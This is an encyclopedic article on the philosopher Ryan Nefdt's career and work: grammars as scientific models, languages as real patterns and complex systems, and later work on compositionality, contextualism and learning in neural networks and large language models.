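# Ryan Nefdt: career and work in the philosophy of linguistics and AI

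## Education and doctoral work, to 2016

Ryan Nefdt is a South African philosopher of linguistics, the field that asks what languages are, what linguists' theories describe and what kind of science linguistics is. He is a professor at the University of Cape Town and, from 2024 to 2026, a senior research fellow at the University of Bristol. His early work asks whether a grammar, a linguist's formal description of the rules or structure of a language, is a scientific model and, if so, what it is a model of. Much the same question now arises about large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Nefdt describes their role in cognitive science as his most recent project on the University of Cape Town's *Professor Ryan Nefdt* page.

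### Cape Town, Amsterdam, St Andrews

Nefdt earned his first degrees at the University of Cape Town, where the philosopher Bernhard Weiss taught him during his master's. He studied for the Master of Logic at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation from 2011 to 2013, according to the institute's *Ryan Nefdt* page. Reinhard Blutner and Henk Zeevat trained him in formal syntax and semantics, the mathematical study of sentence structure and meaning. They also taught him optimality theory, which selects the best of many candidate forms by ranking the constraints each one breaks.

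He then moved to the University of St Andrews for a PhD, which he completed with *The Foundations of Linguistics* (2016). Ephraim Glick and Josh Dever supervised it. Nefdt worked with Dever at the University of Texas at Austin. He also spent time at Michigan, where Lawrence Sklar introduced him to the philosophy of physics, and at Yale, where Zoltán Szabó advised him on the chapters about meaning and realism. He finished the doctorate quickly, in two years according to the University of Cape Town (2020), or two years and six months according to the same university's *NRF P-rating for young UCT philosopher*.

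Geoffrey Pullum, a linguist at Edinburgh, had no formal role in the PhD but clearly influenced it. He commented in detail on a draft and met Nefdt several times to discuss the history of formal syntax. Nefdt calls him "a personal hero". Nefdt also uses ideas from Pullum and Barbara Scholz, who had questioned the common claim that languages are infinite and had distinguished grammars that generate sentences from grammars that only state conditions a sentence must meet.

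### What is a language?

In generative grammar, the tradition Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s, linguists explain language by explicit rules that they believe speakers know unconsciously. Early versions consisted largely of rewriting rules, which turn a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, the verb phrase into a verb and another noun phrase, and so on down to the words. Because some rules can apply to their own output (*very intelligent*, *very very intelligent*), a short list of rules can produce an unlimited number of sentences. Chomsky took the format from the logician Emil Post, who used rewriting systems to model proof. In 1965 Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker says and understands on a given occasion, which is subject to slips and lapses of memory, and he argued that linguists should study competence.

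Philosophers and linguists disagree about what the speaker knows. Mentalists such as Chomsky (Nefdt calls them "conceptualists") hold that a language is a state of the mind, and ultimately of the brain. Nominalists identify a language with a body of utterances and public conventions, and Leonard Bloomfield and other American linguists before Chomsky took a similar approach. The Platonists Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal hold that a language is an abstract object, outside space and time like a number, which would make linguistics a formal science alongside mathematics.

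Postal argues that mentalism is incoherent because brains are finite, while mentalists say that languages are infinite. One can ask when and where somebody uttered a Spanish sentence, but not where the sentence itself is. In 1984 Postal and Terence Langendoen argued that a language is too large to be a set, so no system of rewriting rules could list it. Their proof uses an endless series of sentences such as *I exist*, *I know that I exist*, *I know that I know that I exist*. Joining the members of any subset with *and* produces another sentence. By Cantor's theorem a set always has more subsets than members, so whatever set one proposes as the whole language, coordination produces sentences that it leaves out. The proof needs infinitely long sentences, however, because the series has no more finite subsets than members, and a mentalist can deny that infinitely long sentences exist.

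### Three grades of mathematical involvement

Nefdt thinks that mentalists and Platonists made the same mistake. He distinguishes formalisation, which uses logic or mathematics to make a theory precise without adding to what it claims about the world, from mathematisation, which turns the phenomenon itself into a mathematical object. Writing meanings in the notation of functions is formalisation, whereas Wolfram Hinzen and Juan Uriagereka's claim that a Turing machine in the brain computes the functions in a grammar is mathematisation. Nefdt also counts as mathematisation some of Chomsky's remarks on Merge, the operation that combines two items into a set. Applying Merge repeatedly to a single word gives a result that behaves like the counting numbers, which led Chomsky to suggest that arithmetic may derive from language.

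Physicists also use infinities. They explain phase transitions, such as boiling, by assuming infinitely many particles, but they don't infer that a real liquid contains infinitely many. According to Nefdt, linguists made the parallel inference when they built infinity into their rules and then looked for it in the brain, and Platonists went further by placing language outside the brain altogether.

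His remedy is to ask how much the mathematics in a grammar commits a linguist to saying about language itself. He sets out three grades of commitment:

- On the first grade a grammar is a scientific model, a simplified representation that scientists use to study, predict or explain a real system. Using it commits nobody to a view of what language consists of, or even to the claim that language shares the grammar's structure.
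- On the second grade, where Nefdt places most mentalists, a grammar is a theory of what is in the speaker's head. Its structure matches the speaker's knowledge, its posits are really there, and its rules track the mechanisms of processing.
- On the third grade a grammar is a mathematical theory, like set theory, and describes an object as abstract as itself.

Nefdt defends the first, and explains it with a traveller called Kagiso who is planning a trip around New York by subway. A graph showing only the distances and times between stations will serve him well, even though it doesn't show the actual lines or explain how the brakes work. He could even use a map of the Kiev metro, if somebody had matched its stations to New York's so that the distances and times were correct.

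The supporting arguments come mostly from other sciences. One mathematical structure can describe both a pendulum and an electrical circuit. Conversely, grammars with quite different rules can generate exactly the same sentences, a problem W. V. Quine had already put to Chomsky. So a good model need not share its structure uniquely with its target. The things it posits need not exist either. The biologist Ronald Fisher used a model of organisms with three sexes to explain why most animal species have equal numbers of males and females. A model also need not describe the real mechanism. A binary procedure for multiplication might match how long people take to multiply and where they make mistakes, even if nobody multiplies that way in their head.

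This lets the mentalist reply to Postal that the grammar is infinite but the brain it models is finite. Postal had anticipated this reply and thought it silly, like idealising the solar system as having infinitely many planets. Nefdt answers that astronomers would be entitled to that assumption if they found it useful. He adds, following the computer scientist Walter Savitch, that a large finite set is often simpler to describe if treated as infinite. The second answer is stronger because it gives linguists a reason to make the false assumption.

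Nefdt cites experimental evidence against the second grade. Early psycholinguists proposed that a sentence's complexity depends on how many grammatical rules go into deriving it, and the proposal failed. In 1989 Wayne Cowart reported that right-handed people with left-handed relatives are more tolerant of certain violations of subjacency, a limit on how far a phrase can move within a sentence. Nefdt credits Pullum with the point that such a finding ought to matter to the people who write grammars if grammars are theories of brain states, yet it has no place in their grammars. Nefdt also considers a repair by Kent Johnson, who compares grammars to measurement scales, since we assign numbers to temperatures without supposing that there are numbers inside the thermometer. But a scale requires a proof that it maps systematically onto the thing measured, and nobody has one for grammars and brains.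 Nefdt concludes that the second grade is "not indefensible but rather inarticulate".

The third grade fails because linguistics and mathematics use different methods. For mathematical purposes, proving an object consistent is enough to show that it exists, but a linguist with a consistent set of rules still has to find out whether anybody speaks that way. Even if linguistics were mathematics, Platonism would not follow, because philosophers of mathematics disagree about whether abstract objects exist.

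Nefdt separates the method of linguistics from its ontology, the question of what sort of thing a language is. In an example from Alexander George, astronomers count planets using numbers, which may well be abstract, but astronomy is not the study of numbers. Similarly, how linguists work determines what kind of science linguistics is. A mentalist, a Platonist and a nominalist can therefore use the same grammar and argue separately about what it describes. Nefdt acknowledges that this neutrality has a drawback for Chomsky's followers, who want to say that the rules are in the speaker's head, because a grammar of the first grade does not justify that claim.

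### Modelling in syntax and semantics

The middle part of the thesis tests this view against what linguists do. Nefdt developed part of it in a journal paper of the same year, *Scientific modelling in generative grammar and the dynamic turn in syntax*. The argument, which also appears in two chapters of the thesis, starts from the philosopher Michael Weisberg's notion of minimalist idealisation, in which a modeller keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. The standard example is the Ising model in physics, which represents the particles of a magnet as points on a line, each in one of two states.

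Nefdt finds the same habit throughout generative grammar. Chomsky's 1965 theory had many phrase-structure rules. In the 1970s linguists reduced them to three general schemas, and by the 1990s Chomsky was trying to use only Merge. A related habit is to isolate parts of the system from one another. In the 1981 theory, separate modules handle grammatical case and the roles of giver and receiver, so the form *Bruto* in the Latin for "Caesar gave the money to Brutus" has two independent explanations.

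Dynamic syntax is the hard case. Ruth Kempson, Ronnie Cann and their colleagues build up an interpretation word by word, as a listener does, and they reject both the split between competence and performance and the idea that syntax works independently of meaning. They start from real conversation, as when a child asks to stay at home and the mother answers "By yourself?" *Yourself* has nothing to refer back to in that fragment, but people still understand it. Nefdt accepts that this is a new theory but denies that it is a new way of modelling, because its proponents still want the smallest mechanism that will produce the phenomenon. In his view, they have only moved the starting point from the sentence to the dialogue.

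Nefdt considers the objection that any theory could count as minimal by so loose a standard. His counterexample is Pullum and Scholz's other family of grammars, those that state conditions on sentences. Linguists in that family add more and more information about sound, form and meaning to each expression, rather than paring the model down. The claim is less secure for isolation, which Nefdt admits is harder to find in dynamic syntax.

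Nefdt argues that formal semanticists are applied mathematicians, but that they apply their mathematics to the structures that syntax supplies, so their work relates to the world only through those structures. Similarly, an engineer uses perfect geometrical shapes to reason about a bridge that contains none. Nefdt excludes distributional semantics from this account because its practitioners take a word's meaning directly from the contexts in which it occurs.

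### Structural realism and quasi-concrete languages

If a grammar may be false in so many respects, its success needs explaining. Instrumentalists, who regard models only as useful tools, cannot explain it; Nefdt says that they make "a miracle of the work of models". But realists who take successful theories to be true must contend with the fact that scientists have discarded many theories that once worked, including Newton's physics, which is a reason to expect that they will discard today's. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic meta-induction. It is a serious problem for generative grammar, because Chomsky made "deep structure" central in the 1960s and had given it up by 1995.

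Structural realism is the view that science gets the structure of the world right, and that this structure survives when scientists replace their theories and the objects those theories posit. Nefdt borrows it from the philosophers John Worrall and James Ladyman. He suggests that in linguistics, the tree and the relations among its nodes carry over from one generative theory to the next and into dynamic syntax. On this view, one can be a realist about structures while being an instrumentalist about the models that identify them.

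Nefdt calls this five-page chapter speculative, and it leaves a difficulty unresolved. Some grammars nest phrases inside phrases and others link words directly to each other, yet many of these rival systems provably generate the same sentences. Nefdt says such proofs mean little to a working linguist, because the structures differ. But a structural realist must then explain which structure the language has, and the chapter does not. He returned to the subject in a later chapter, *Linguistics as a science of structure*, where he concedes that major shifts of theory have exposed linguistics to the pessimistic argument and defends structural realism as the solution.

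The last part of the thesis is about what languages are. Nefdt wants a realist account that allows for creativity and infinity, treats sentences as types instead of individual utterances, and keeps a language constrained by the minds of its speakers. Platonism fails the last requirement because it is hard to see how a child could learn a language that lies outside space and time, and Postal even allows for natural languages that nobody could learn.

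Nefdt agrees with Pullum and Scholz that creativity does not require infinity. They observe that there are roughly 10<sup>34</sup> possible Japanese haiku, a finite number that poets will never exhaust. Nefdt still keeps infinity, but as a capacity to go on making sentences, like the capacity to go on counting, rather than as a completed collection. This is a little awkward to reconcile with the first part of the thesis, where infinity was a convenience of the model.

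Nefdt draws his positive account from the philosophy of mathematics. Stewart Shapiro holds that the number 2 is nothing more than a place in the structure of the natural numbers. Nefdt argues that words and sentences are likewise places in linguistic structures, but that they are also more than that. *Thabo works the car* is ungrammatical because of a requirement specific to the verb *work*, which the shape of the syntax tree alone does not explain. Words also have spoken, signed and written tokens. He therefore calls linguistic structures "quasi-concrete", Charles Parsons's term for abstract objects with representations in the physical world. He compares them to the University of St Andrews, which can change its buildings and remain the same university but would cease to exist if its whole arrangement were lost. A language can die in the same way, and it can also be revived, as Hebrew was.

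Nefdt published a version of this argument as *Languages and other abstract structures* (2018). He presented it as both an extension of Katz and Postal's realism and a criticism of their Platonism. By the time of his inaugural lecture, which the university announced in *UCT lecture explores the formal foundations of natural language* (2026), he was describing language as made up of "real patterns", which are regularities that let us describe the data more briefly than by listing it all.

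## Cape Town and the books on linguistic structure

After his PhD, Nefdt returned to South Africa, where he held an Oppenheimer postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Cape Town and a Mellon lectureship at the University of the Western Cape. By 2020 he had a permanent post in Cape Town's philosophy department, where he started as a lecturer and became a senior lecturer within a year. He was an associate professor by June 2023, when Oxford University Press published *Language, Science, and Structure*, and has since become a full professor.

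In 2021 South Africa's National Research Foundation gave Nefdt a P-rating, its grade for young researchers it expects to become international leaders. He told the University of Cape Town that he was ready to collect his thoughts "into monograph form". He had already published parts of the argument in papers such as *The Ontology of Words* (2019) and *Structural Realism and Generative Grammar* (2020). He also won a fellowship for 2021 at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science, which suited the project because the book treats the philosophy of linguistics as a branch of the philosophy of science.

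Geoffrey Pullum, who had influenced Nefdt's thesis, became his co-author. Pullum, Barbara Scholz and Francis Jeffry Pelletier had written the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Philosophy of Linguistics* in 2011, and Nefdt joined them for the 2022 version, according to the *Barbara C. Scholz* page on Philosophie.ch. The entry groups linguists by what they think linguistics is about. Externalists study the utterances people produce, emergentists study how language arises from communication and social life, and essentialists look for abstract principles behind speakers' judgements of what is grammatical.

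Nefdt wrote *Conceptual engineering: a road map to practice* (2022) with Manuel Gustavo Isaac and Steffen Koch. Conceptual engineers assess and try to improve our concepts, instead of only describing them. Philosophers disagree about what it means to design or repair a concept, and many who discuss the subject never explain what they think a concept is. Isaac lists Nefdt among the few who do.

### Real patterns

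In *Language, Science, and Structure*, Nefdt takes up a question his thesis had left open: if rival grammars generate the same sentences, which structure does the language have? He first declines to join any of the existing camps, writing that he is not "a mentalist, platonist, nominalist, or a pluralist" (quoted in András Kertész's 2025 review, *Ryan M. Nefdt*). He thinks the traditional positions are wrong to treat each language as a separate object. Anti-realists, who regard languages as convenient fictions, and pluralists, who think a language is several kinds of thing at once, both point to facts that need explaining but do not explain them.

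Katz and Postal had claimed that every alternative to mentalism, Platonism and nominalism reduces to one of the three. Nefdt found his alternative in a 1991 paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who drew on information theory to ask what makes a pattern real. A message contains a pattern if the receiver can reconstruct it from something shorter, and is random if it can only be sent in full.

Christopher Viger (2026), in the review *Ryan Nefdt's Language, Science, and Structure*, gives the example of a thousand digits that alternate between 1 and 0. Writing them out takes a thousand characters, while the phrase "alternate 1 and 0 for a thousand digits, starting with 1" takes 56, and changing one word would make it describe a million digits. The results of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly have no such description. A sequence can also have a pattern despite some noise. If five of the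 alternating digits were wrong, the phrase plus a list of the five exceptions would still be much shorter than the full sequence.

Dennett extended the idea with the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step.

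These rules determine everything that happens, but people who watch the grid soon start talking about objects. A block is a square of four cells that never changes. A blinker is a row of three that flips between horizontal and vertical. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears one square along the diagonal every four steps. To find where a glider will be after 400 steps, one could apply the rules to every cell 400 times or move the glider 100 squares diagonally. The shortcut fails if the glider hits something, but otherwise it gives the right answer with far less work.

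Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are real in the same way that gliders are. We predict what people will do from what they want and believe, without working out the physics of their brains. The predictions can be wrong, but they succeed often enough to show that the pattern is there.

### Grammars as compression

Nefdt applies this to language by treating grammars as "compression algorithms". A small grammar of English shows how much compression is possible. It has three rules:

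- A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
- A verb phrase is a verb followed by a noun phrase.
- A noun phrase is a determiner followed by a noun.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of 2 determiners, 10 nouns and 10 transitive verbs. These form 2 × 10 = 20 noun phrases and 20 × 10 × 20 = 4,000 sentences like *the dog sees a cat*. A list of those sentences would contain 20,000 words, while the grammar consists of only 22 words and the three rules. An eleventh noun would add 840 sentences.

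Besides compression, Nefdt requires a grammar to identify structures that are indispensable to the pattern. In *Patterns and Linguistic Reality* (2026), a later defence of the book, he gives three conditions for what he calls a linguistically real pattern. It must be predictable from the language data. A grammar must model it by assigning structures to sentences, as well as generating the right strings of words. There must also be a unique mapping between the strings and those structures.

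The account also narrows the gap between theoretical linguists, who usually write rules that allow or forbid a construction, and computational linguists, who work with probabilities. In his book *Real patterns and the structure of language*, Nefdt (2023) argues that all-or-nothing rules are a special case of continuous processes, so theoretical linguists have no reason to exclude statistical methods. He translates several ideas from information theory into the terms of formal grammar, including the Levenshtein distance, which measures how similar two strings are by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

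### Rival grammars and changing theories

Viger doubts that compression leads to the real structure of a language. Many grammars may generate exactly the right sentences and be impossible to shorten, yet not represent the structure of English. Nefdt's examples show that one grammar makes a certain structure easier to see than another does, which is much weaker than showing that the structure is indispensable.

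The toy grammar illustrates the problem. A second grammar could keep its rule for noun phrases but build each sentence by joining a noun phrase and a verb into one unit, then adding another noun phrase. This grammar would treat *the dog sees* as a unit, whereas the original treats *sees a cat* as one. Since both have the same vocabulary, the same number of rules and the same 4,000 sentences, compression gives no reason to prefer either.

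More data helps only up to a point. In *the dog sees a cat and so does the bird*, the words *so does* stand in for *sees a cat*, which supports the original grouping. But *the dog sees and the bird hears a cat* supports the other grouping.

Nefdt can reply that linguists do not have to choose a single best grammar. As in the thesis, he regards grammars as scientific models, and he argues that different models can pick out different aspects of one underlying structure. For example, a phrase-structure tree makes it clearer how words group into larger units, while a dependency graph makes it clearer who does what to whom. The graph links words directly, so that in *the dog sees a cat* the verb connects to *dog* and *cat*, and each noun connects to its determiner.

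Many linguists regard dependency grammar and phrase-structure grammar as two notations for the same thing. In *Notational variants and cognition* (2023), Nefdt and the psycholinguist Giosuè Baggio argue that facts about cognition could allow a real comparison between them. They review the evidence from linguistics, psycholinguistics and neurolinguistics that dependency structures exist in the mind or brain. They also raise the possibility that people can track both kinds of structure, alternately or in parallel, and that both abilities are part of knowing a language's syntax.

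This fits Viger's suggestion that evidence from other disciplines could reduce the number of acceptable grammars. It also brings Nefdt closer to the mentalists. In the thesis, a grammar could be a good model without matching anything in the speaker's head. If linguists use psychological evidence to choose between equally compact grammars, some match with the speaker's mind starts to matter.

The book also returns to structural realism. Nefdt argues that structure survived as generative linguists moved from rewriting rules to general phrase schemas and then to Merge. He relies on work by Edward Stabler and Edward Keenan, who use symmetry to define what is structural in a grammar. Swapping *dog* and *cat* throughout the 4,000 toy sentences gives the same set of sentences. If *dog* is swapped with *sees* instead, the 1,084 sentences that contained either word become ungrammatical strings such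 as *the sees dog a cat*. Swaps that leave the set unchanged therefore always preserve the difference between nouns and verbs, but not the difference between one noun and another. In principle, linguists could compare two theories by checking whether their symmetries match.

Viger objects that Nefdt never shows the structures that earlier and later theories are supposed to share. The pessimistic argument concerns actual changes of theory, and a method for finding preserved structures does not establish that there are any. Nefdt's account also has an internal tension. If structure survives a change of theory, the old and new grammars must share it, but his compression argument requires only that grammars generate the same sentences. He uses the multiple-models approach to reconcile the two, with each model capturing part of a target that stays the same when the models change. This is coherent,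 but it makes the claim that structure survives harder to test, since a lost structure could always belong to a part of the target that the new model leaves out.

Nefdt applies the same approach beyond syntax. He still sees words as places in a larger structure, and now puts them on a continuum with phrases and rules. He treats sound and meaning as further levels at which linguists can analyse the same system. Sound and meaning can connect without going through syntax, and he thinks this may help explain pidgins and creoles.

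### Languages as complex systems

If languages are patterns, one has to say where they occur. Chomsky locates language in the individual mind, while Nefdt locates it in the linguistic community, which he considers a complex biological system. Speakers' competence, their shared conventions and their environment all affect one another, and the language emerges from these interactions. He includes translation apps in the environment. A bee colony is a simpler case of emergence. A single honey bee behaves in a simple and fairly random way, but a colony can regulate the temperature of its hive and choose a new home with no bee in charge.

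Nefdt's model is systems biology, in which biologists study organisms together with their surroundings and the other organisms they depend on. A lichen, for example, is a partnership between a fungus and algae or bacteria, so a biologist can't describe a lichen by describing only one partner.

Nefdt calls his approach the Maximalist Program, in contrast to Chomsky's Minimalist Program, whose followers try to reduce the core of language to Merge. Chomsky and Robert Berwick argue that language appeared around 100,000 years ago, too recently for gradual evolution, and that a single mutation gave humans Merge. Nefdt points out that other researchers date the origin of language to at least 400,000 years ago. He also cites a 2020 calculation by Bart de Boer and colleagues, who accepted the short timescale and still found that several small mutations were more likely to have spread through the population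 than one large one. The calculation makes gradual evolution more plausible whichever date is right, though it does not identify the smaller changes.

His comparison with biology is less convincing where it rests on shared mathematics. Biologists' gene networks and linguists' trees are both graphs, but graphs also represent unrelated things such as subway maps. His proposal for connecting the parts of language is more specific. It draws on the synchronous grammars of Stuart Shieber and Yves Schabes, in which each sentence has one tree for its syntax and another for its meaning, with links between corresponding points. When a linguist substitutes a phrase in one tree, the linked part of the other changes with it. Nefdt suggests that linguists could add linked structures for sound, social context and even regions of the brain.

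In 2025 the philosopher Kate Stanton used a railway map to argue that Nefdt's account counts too many things as languages. She treated the stations around Liverpool Central as states and assigned a probability to each journey between them. The map then met all three of Nefdt's conditions, which would make it a language. Nefdt answers that his first condition requires a pattern to be *grammatically* predictable, and that he means patterns that linguistic communities produce. A railway map has a syntax of sorts, as music does, but no linguistic community generates it.

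The word *grammatically* helps little, because applying it requires already knowing which systems count as linguistic. The appeal to communities does exclude the map, but, as Stanton had anticipated, if something other than structure separates languages from railway maps, a language is not purely a structure. Nefdt accepts this. He says that structure comes first in his account but is not all there is, and he denies that structural realists must think it is. His account therefore depends heavily on his description of a linguistic community, because the three formal conditions cannot identify a language without it.

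Stanton also questioned his treatment of meaning. She argued that saying a formal model determines the meaning of *dog* is like saying a mathematical model determines the weather. Nefdt replies that conventions or mental processes may give words their meanings. He claims that a word's meaning depends on its place in a larger system, and admits that he has only sketched how this would work.

A few months after ChatGPT became popular, Nefdt applied the account to LLMs. If language is a social phenomenon, AI is still some way from having it. If Chomsky is right that children have an innate language system that needs very little data to activate, LLMs are unlikely to be linguistic, because they need enormous amounts. But if a language is just a very large collection of sentences that follow rules, AI could be "super-linguistic". On Nefdt's own view, learning a language means separating patterns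 from noise. One learner might do this through innate predispositions, and another through a great deal of statistical processing. Linguists could therefore use LLMs alongside grammars and observations of social behaviour to study the same complex system.

### *The Philosophy of Theoretical Linguistics*

Nefdt's next book, *The Philosophy of Theoretical Linguistics* (2024), introduces the field and argues for his own views. According to the New Books Network, it covers what he calls a "Goldilocks zone" between the study of particular languages and the philosophy of language. He defines theoretical linguistics by its questions: what language is, how people acquire it, how linguistic communication is possible and how language evolved. A linguist's answer to the first question limits the answers available to the others.

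He then looks for assumptions that rival theories share. In syntax he finds three: rules combine smaller units into larger ones, the rules are not reducible to meaning, and some of them can apply to their own output. Nefdt argues that even William Croft's Radical Construction Grammar fits, although Croft rejects formal syntax in favour of constructions specific to each language. There are still rules, because only certain kinds of word can fill the gaps in a construction such as *X is more Adj than Y*.

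Another chapter discusses impossible languages, which are invented languages with rules that some linguists think humans cannot acquire as they acquire ordinary ones. The neuroscientist Andrea Moro found that people use different areas of the brain for rules based on hierarchical structure and rules based on the linear order of words. Nefdt objects that Moro's subjects did learn the supposedly impossible languages. He prefers a scale on which a language is less possible the more linguists would have to change their theories to accommodate it. He takes being learnable and usable as the natural properties of a language. Konstantinos Voudouris and Niall Roe (2024), in *Metatheoretical Linguistics*, reply that Moro claimed only that people would learn such languages differently. They add that "learnable" and "usable" depend on theory as much as Merge does, and that Nefdt defines them less carefully.

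Voudouris and Roe mainly criticize Nefdt for sketching connections between linguistics and other fields without developing them far enough for linguists to use. They cannot tell, for instance, what he wants to add when he proposes that phonologists treat speech sounds and signs as motor actions, since he cites existing models that already do so.

They also think he defends the wrong kind of pluralism. Nefdt favours a broad conception of language partly because it lets linguists use more methods, including machine learning. Voudouris and Roe compare this to digging for treasure at a hardware store because it has the most shovels. They would rather have several research programmes with different and sometimes incompatible conceptions of language. This is a good reply to the argument from methods, since the range of available tools cannot settle what language is. It has less force against the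 Maximalist Program, because Nefdt also has evolutionary evidence that language arose from many interacting causes.

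## From neural networks to language models, 2020 to 2024

In August 2019, Nefdt attended a workshop in Leiden on compositionality in brains and machines. In February 2020, nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines*. In it, he asks whether anyone could tell if a neural network works out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, as linguists generally think people do.

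### The puzzle about compositionality

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. It would explain why someone who understands *the dog chased the cat* also understands *the cat chased the dog*, even if they have never heard it before.

Nefdt argues that every version of the principle requires meaningful parts, and that these are harder to pick out than they look. In *a man walked into the room*, the words *man walked* are a part of the sentence but not a unit of it. Even a grammatical unit may contribute nothing to the meaning, like *it* in *it is raining*. For Nefdt, a part is meaningful only if it plays a significant role in the meaning of the whole. He then distinguishes three properties that people run together when they call a system compositional:

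- Process compositionality: the system works out the meaning of the whole from the meanings of its parts.
- State compositionality: the result has meaningful parts, however the system arrived at it.
- Outcome compositionality: the output has compositional structure, even if the system handled only uninterpreted symbols.

In an example Nefdt adapts from Zoltán Szabó, a child called Arthur has learned that people say *rain is falling* on the same occasions as *it is raining*. He also knows the sentence *this is an apple*, but he doesn't understand *this apple is falling*. He has memorised *rain is falling* as a whole and doesn't use its meaningful parts to understand it. For outcome compositionality, Nefdt imagines a program that turns *John kicked the bucket yesterday* into *John died yesterday*, which it could do by swapping one string of words for another.

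A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight that sets how strongly one affects the next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Programmers choose the architecture and the algorithm, but not the final weights. Philosophers call a computation epistemically opaque when people cannot know or check all the steps that matter. Nefdt thinks that ordinary software can be more or less opaque, and that programmers can often make it less so by dividing a program into modules. Neural networks are harder to divide this way. Researchers know how a network is built, but not which parts of its input it treats as meaningful, and the same uncertainty recurs at each layer.

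Researchers therefore judge networks by their output. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave networks tasks that required systematic rules. The networks failed, and Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks were not compositional. Nefdt objects that they inferred the process from the outcome, when neither guarantees the other. If nobody can identify a network's meaningful parts, it may be impossible to evaluate whether the network is compositional.

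Nefdt's partial solution is to compare networks instead of only looking inside one. Researchers could train networks with different architectures on the same text and look for structure they all share. He takes the idea from Kent Johnson, who proposed that when two grammars make the same predictions in different notations, their real content is what they have in common. Researchers could also use ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what changes, much as neurologists learn from brain damage. But Nefdt cites experiments in which image-recognition networks recovered from such damage after one more round of training, which makes it harder to tell what the missing component did.

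The puzzle is less severe for a trained network. Nefdt relies partly on the weights continuing to change, but they normally stay fixed after training, so researchers can examine a stable system for as long as they like.

In November 2020 the University of Cape Town reported that Nefdt hoped to expand his research into the philosophy of AI. He planned to focus especially on Africa and on how to use machine learning and big data effectively there.

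### Meaning and context

In *Are machines radically contextualist?* (2023), Nefdt turned to what words mean inside a neural network. Contextualists hold that what a word contributes to a sentence depends on the occasion. *The Netherlands is flat* is true if the comparison is with other countries and false if it is with a snooker table. If somebody paints a plant's brown leaves green, *the leaves are green* might be true for a decorator and false for a botanist.

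Moderate contextualists accept that a word sometimes contributes only its standing meaning, the one it has in every context. Radical contextualists say this never happens, because a standing meaning is not the right kind of thing to be part of what a speaker says. Their opponents, the semantic minimalists, think each sentence has a literal meaning of its own, whatever else a speaker uses it to convey.

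Nefdt describes a problem for neural networks that perform language tasks and proposes that meaning in machines is best interpreted as radically contextualist. This is a proposal in metasemantics, which concerns what gives expressions their meanings. He also considers what his proposal might imply for human competence with meaning.

The design of today's LLMs gives the idea some support. They are transformers, a type of network that represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector (a list of numbers). A transformer starts with the same vector for a word every time, then repeatedly adjusts it based on the surrounding words. For each word, it calculates how much weight to give every word in the text, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose that in *the tyre is flat* the weights for *flat* were 0.6 on *flat* itself, 0.3 on *tyre* and 0.1 on the rest. The new vector for *flat* would mix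 information from those words in those proportions. In *the Netherlands is flat*, the mixture would be different.

Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, agrees that this is a form of contextualism, since a transformer almost always adjusts a word's vector. But he denies that it is radical, because the starting vector already carries meaning and is the same kind of object as the adjusted one. In BERT, an early transformer, the starting vectors closest to that of *horse* include those of *horses*, *dog*, *cattle* and *cow*. Grindrod concludes that transformers follow the general idea of radical contextualism but not its strict form. His argument assumes that vectors can be meanings. A radical contextualist could also reply that two vectors may have the same format while only one is complete enough to express what a speaker says.

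The dispute bears on human language because some minimalists argue that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. Grindrod points out that a machine would count against this argument if it worked in a radically contextualist way and still had some of the abilities communication requires. It would show that language can work that way, though not that it does in humans.

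Grindrod also cites a 2020 study in which Christopher Manning and colleagues extracted syntax trees from a transformer's adjusted vectors. Networks are therefore less opaque than Nefdt's puzzle suggested. But his distinction between state and process still applies, because finding a tree in the vectors does not show that the network uses it to compute the sentence's meaning.

### Why LLMs are not general learners

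The success of LLMs revived an old argument about how children learn grammar. Dutch speakers can shorten *dat is goed* ("that is good") to *das goed*, but they cannot shorten *dat is* in *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"). *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) uses this example to explain what linguists call the poverty of the stimulus. Children grasp the difference even though no parent teaches it. Chomsky concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of how languages work. Critics such as Steven Piantadosi reply that LLMs have learned grammar without this inborn knowledge, so children may not need it either.

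Emmanuel Chemla, a researcher at the École normale supérieure in Paris, and Nefdt reject that reply in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024). They argue that LLMs could be evidence against innate biases only if LLMs were general learners, and they find no sense of the term in which LLMs clearly qualify.

No learner is general in the sense of having no inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for one generalisation over another that fits the same data. Without any, a learner could only repeat what it had already seen. For example, a learner that has seen *the dog is barking* become the question *is the dog barking?* could conclude that one moves either the first *is* or the main clause's *is* to the front. Both rules fit the example, but only the main-clause rule turns *the dog that is barking is hungry* into *is the dog that is barking hungry?* Chemla and Nefdt cite experiments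 in which different types of network received the same ambiguous data. Transformers learned rules based on hierarchical structure, while some other types learned rules based on word order.

A weaker idea is that a general learner could acquire any language given enough training. Mark Gold proved results of this kind in 1967, but they allow for unlimited training and approximate learning, and cover only a restricted set of languages. We can infer little from them about what a learner will do with the limited data a child receives.

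"General" might also mean ordinary, so that an LLM is the sort of learner one would get by picking a neural network at random. Chemla and Nefdt argue mainly against this sense. By their estimate, companies and universities have tested millions of models, and they have kept developing the ones that did best. Chemla and Nefdt compare this process to natural selection, although people direct it. The networks that survive it are therefore not a random sample of possible networks.

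The remaining sense is that LLMs learn language in the same way as everything else, whereas many linguists think humans have a separate faculty for language. Engineers now use transformers for many kinds of task, but a large network could contain two smaller ones, each specialised for one task, and a mechanism that sends each input to the right one. From the outside it would look like a single general system. Chemla and Nefdt acknowledge that this makes the notion of a separate faculty almost trivial, and that the same difficulty arises with brains.

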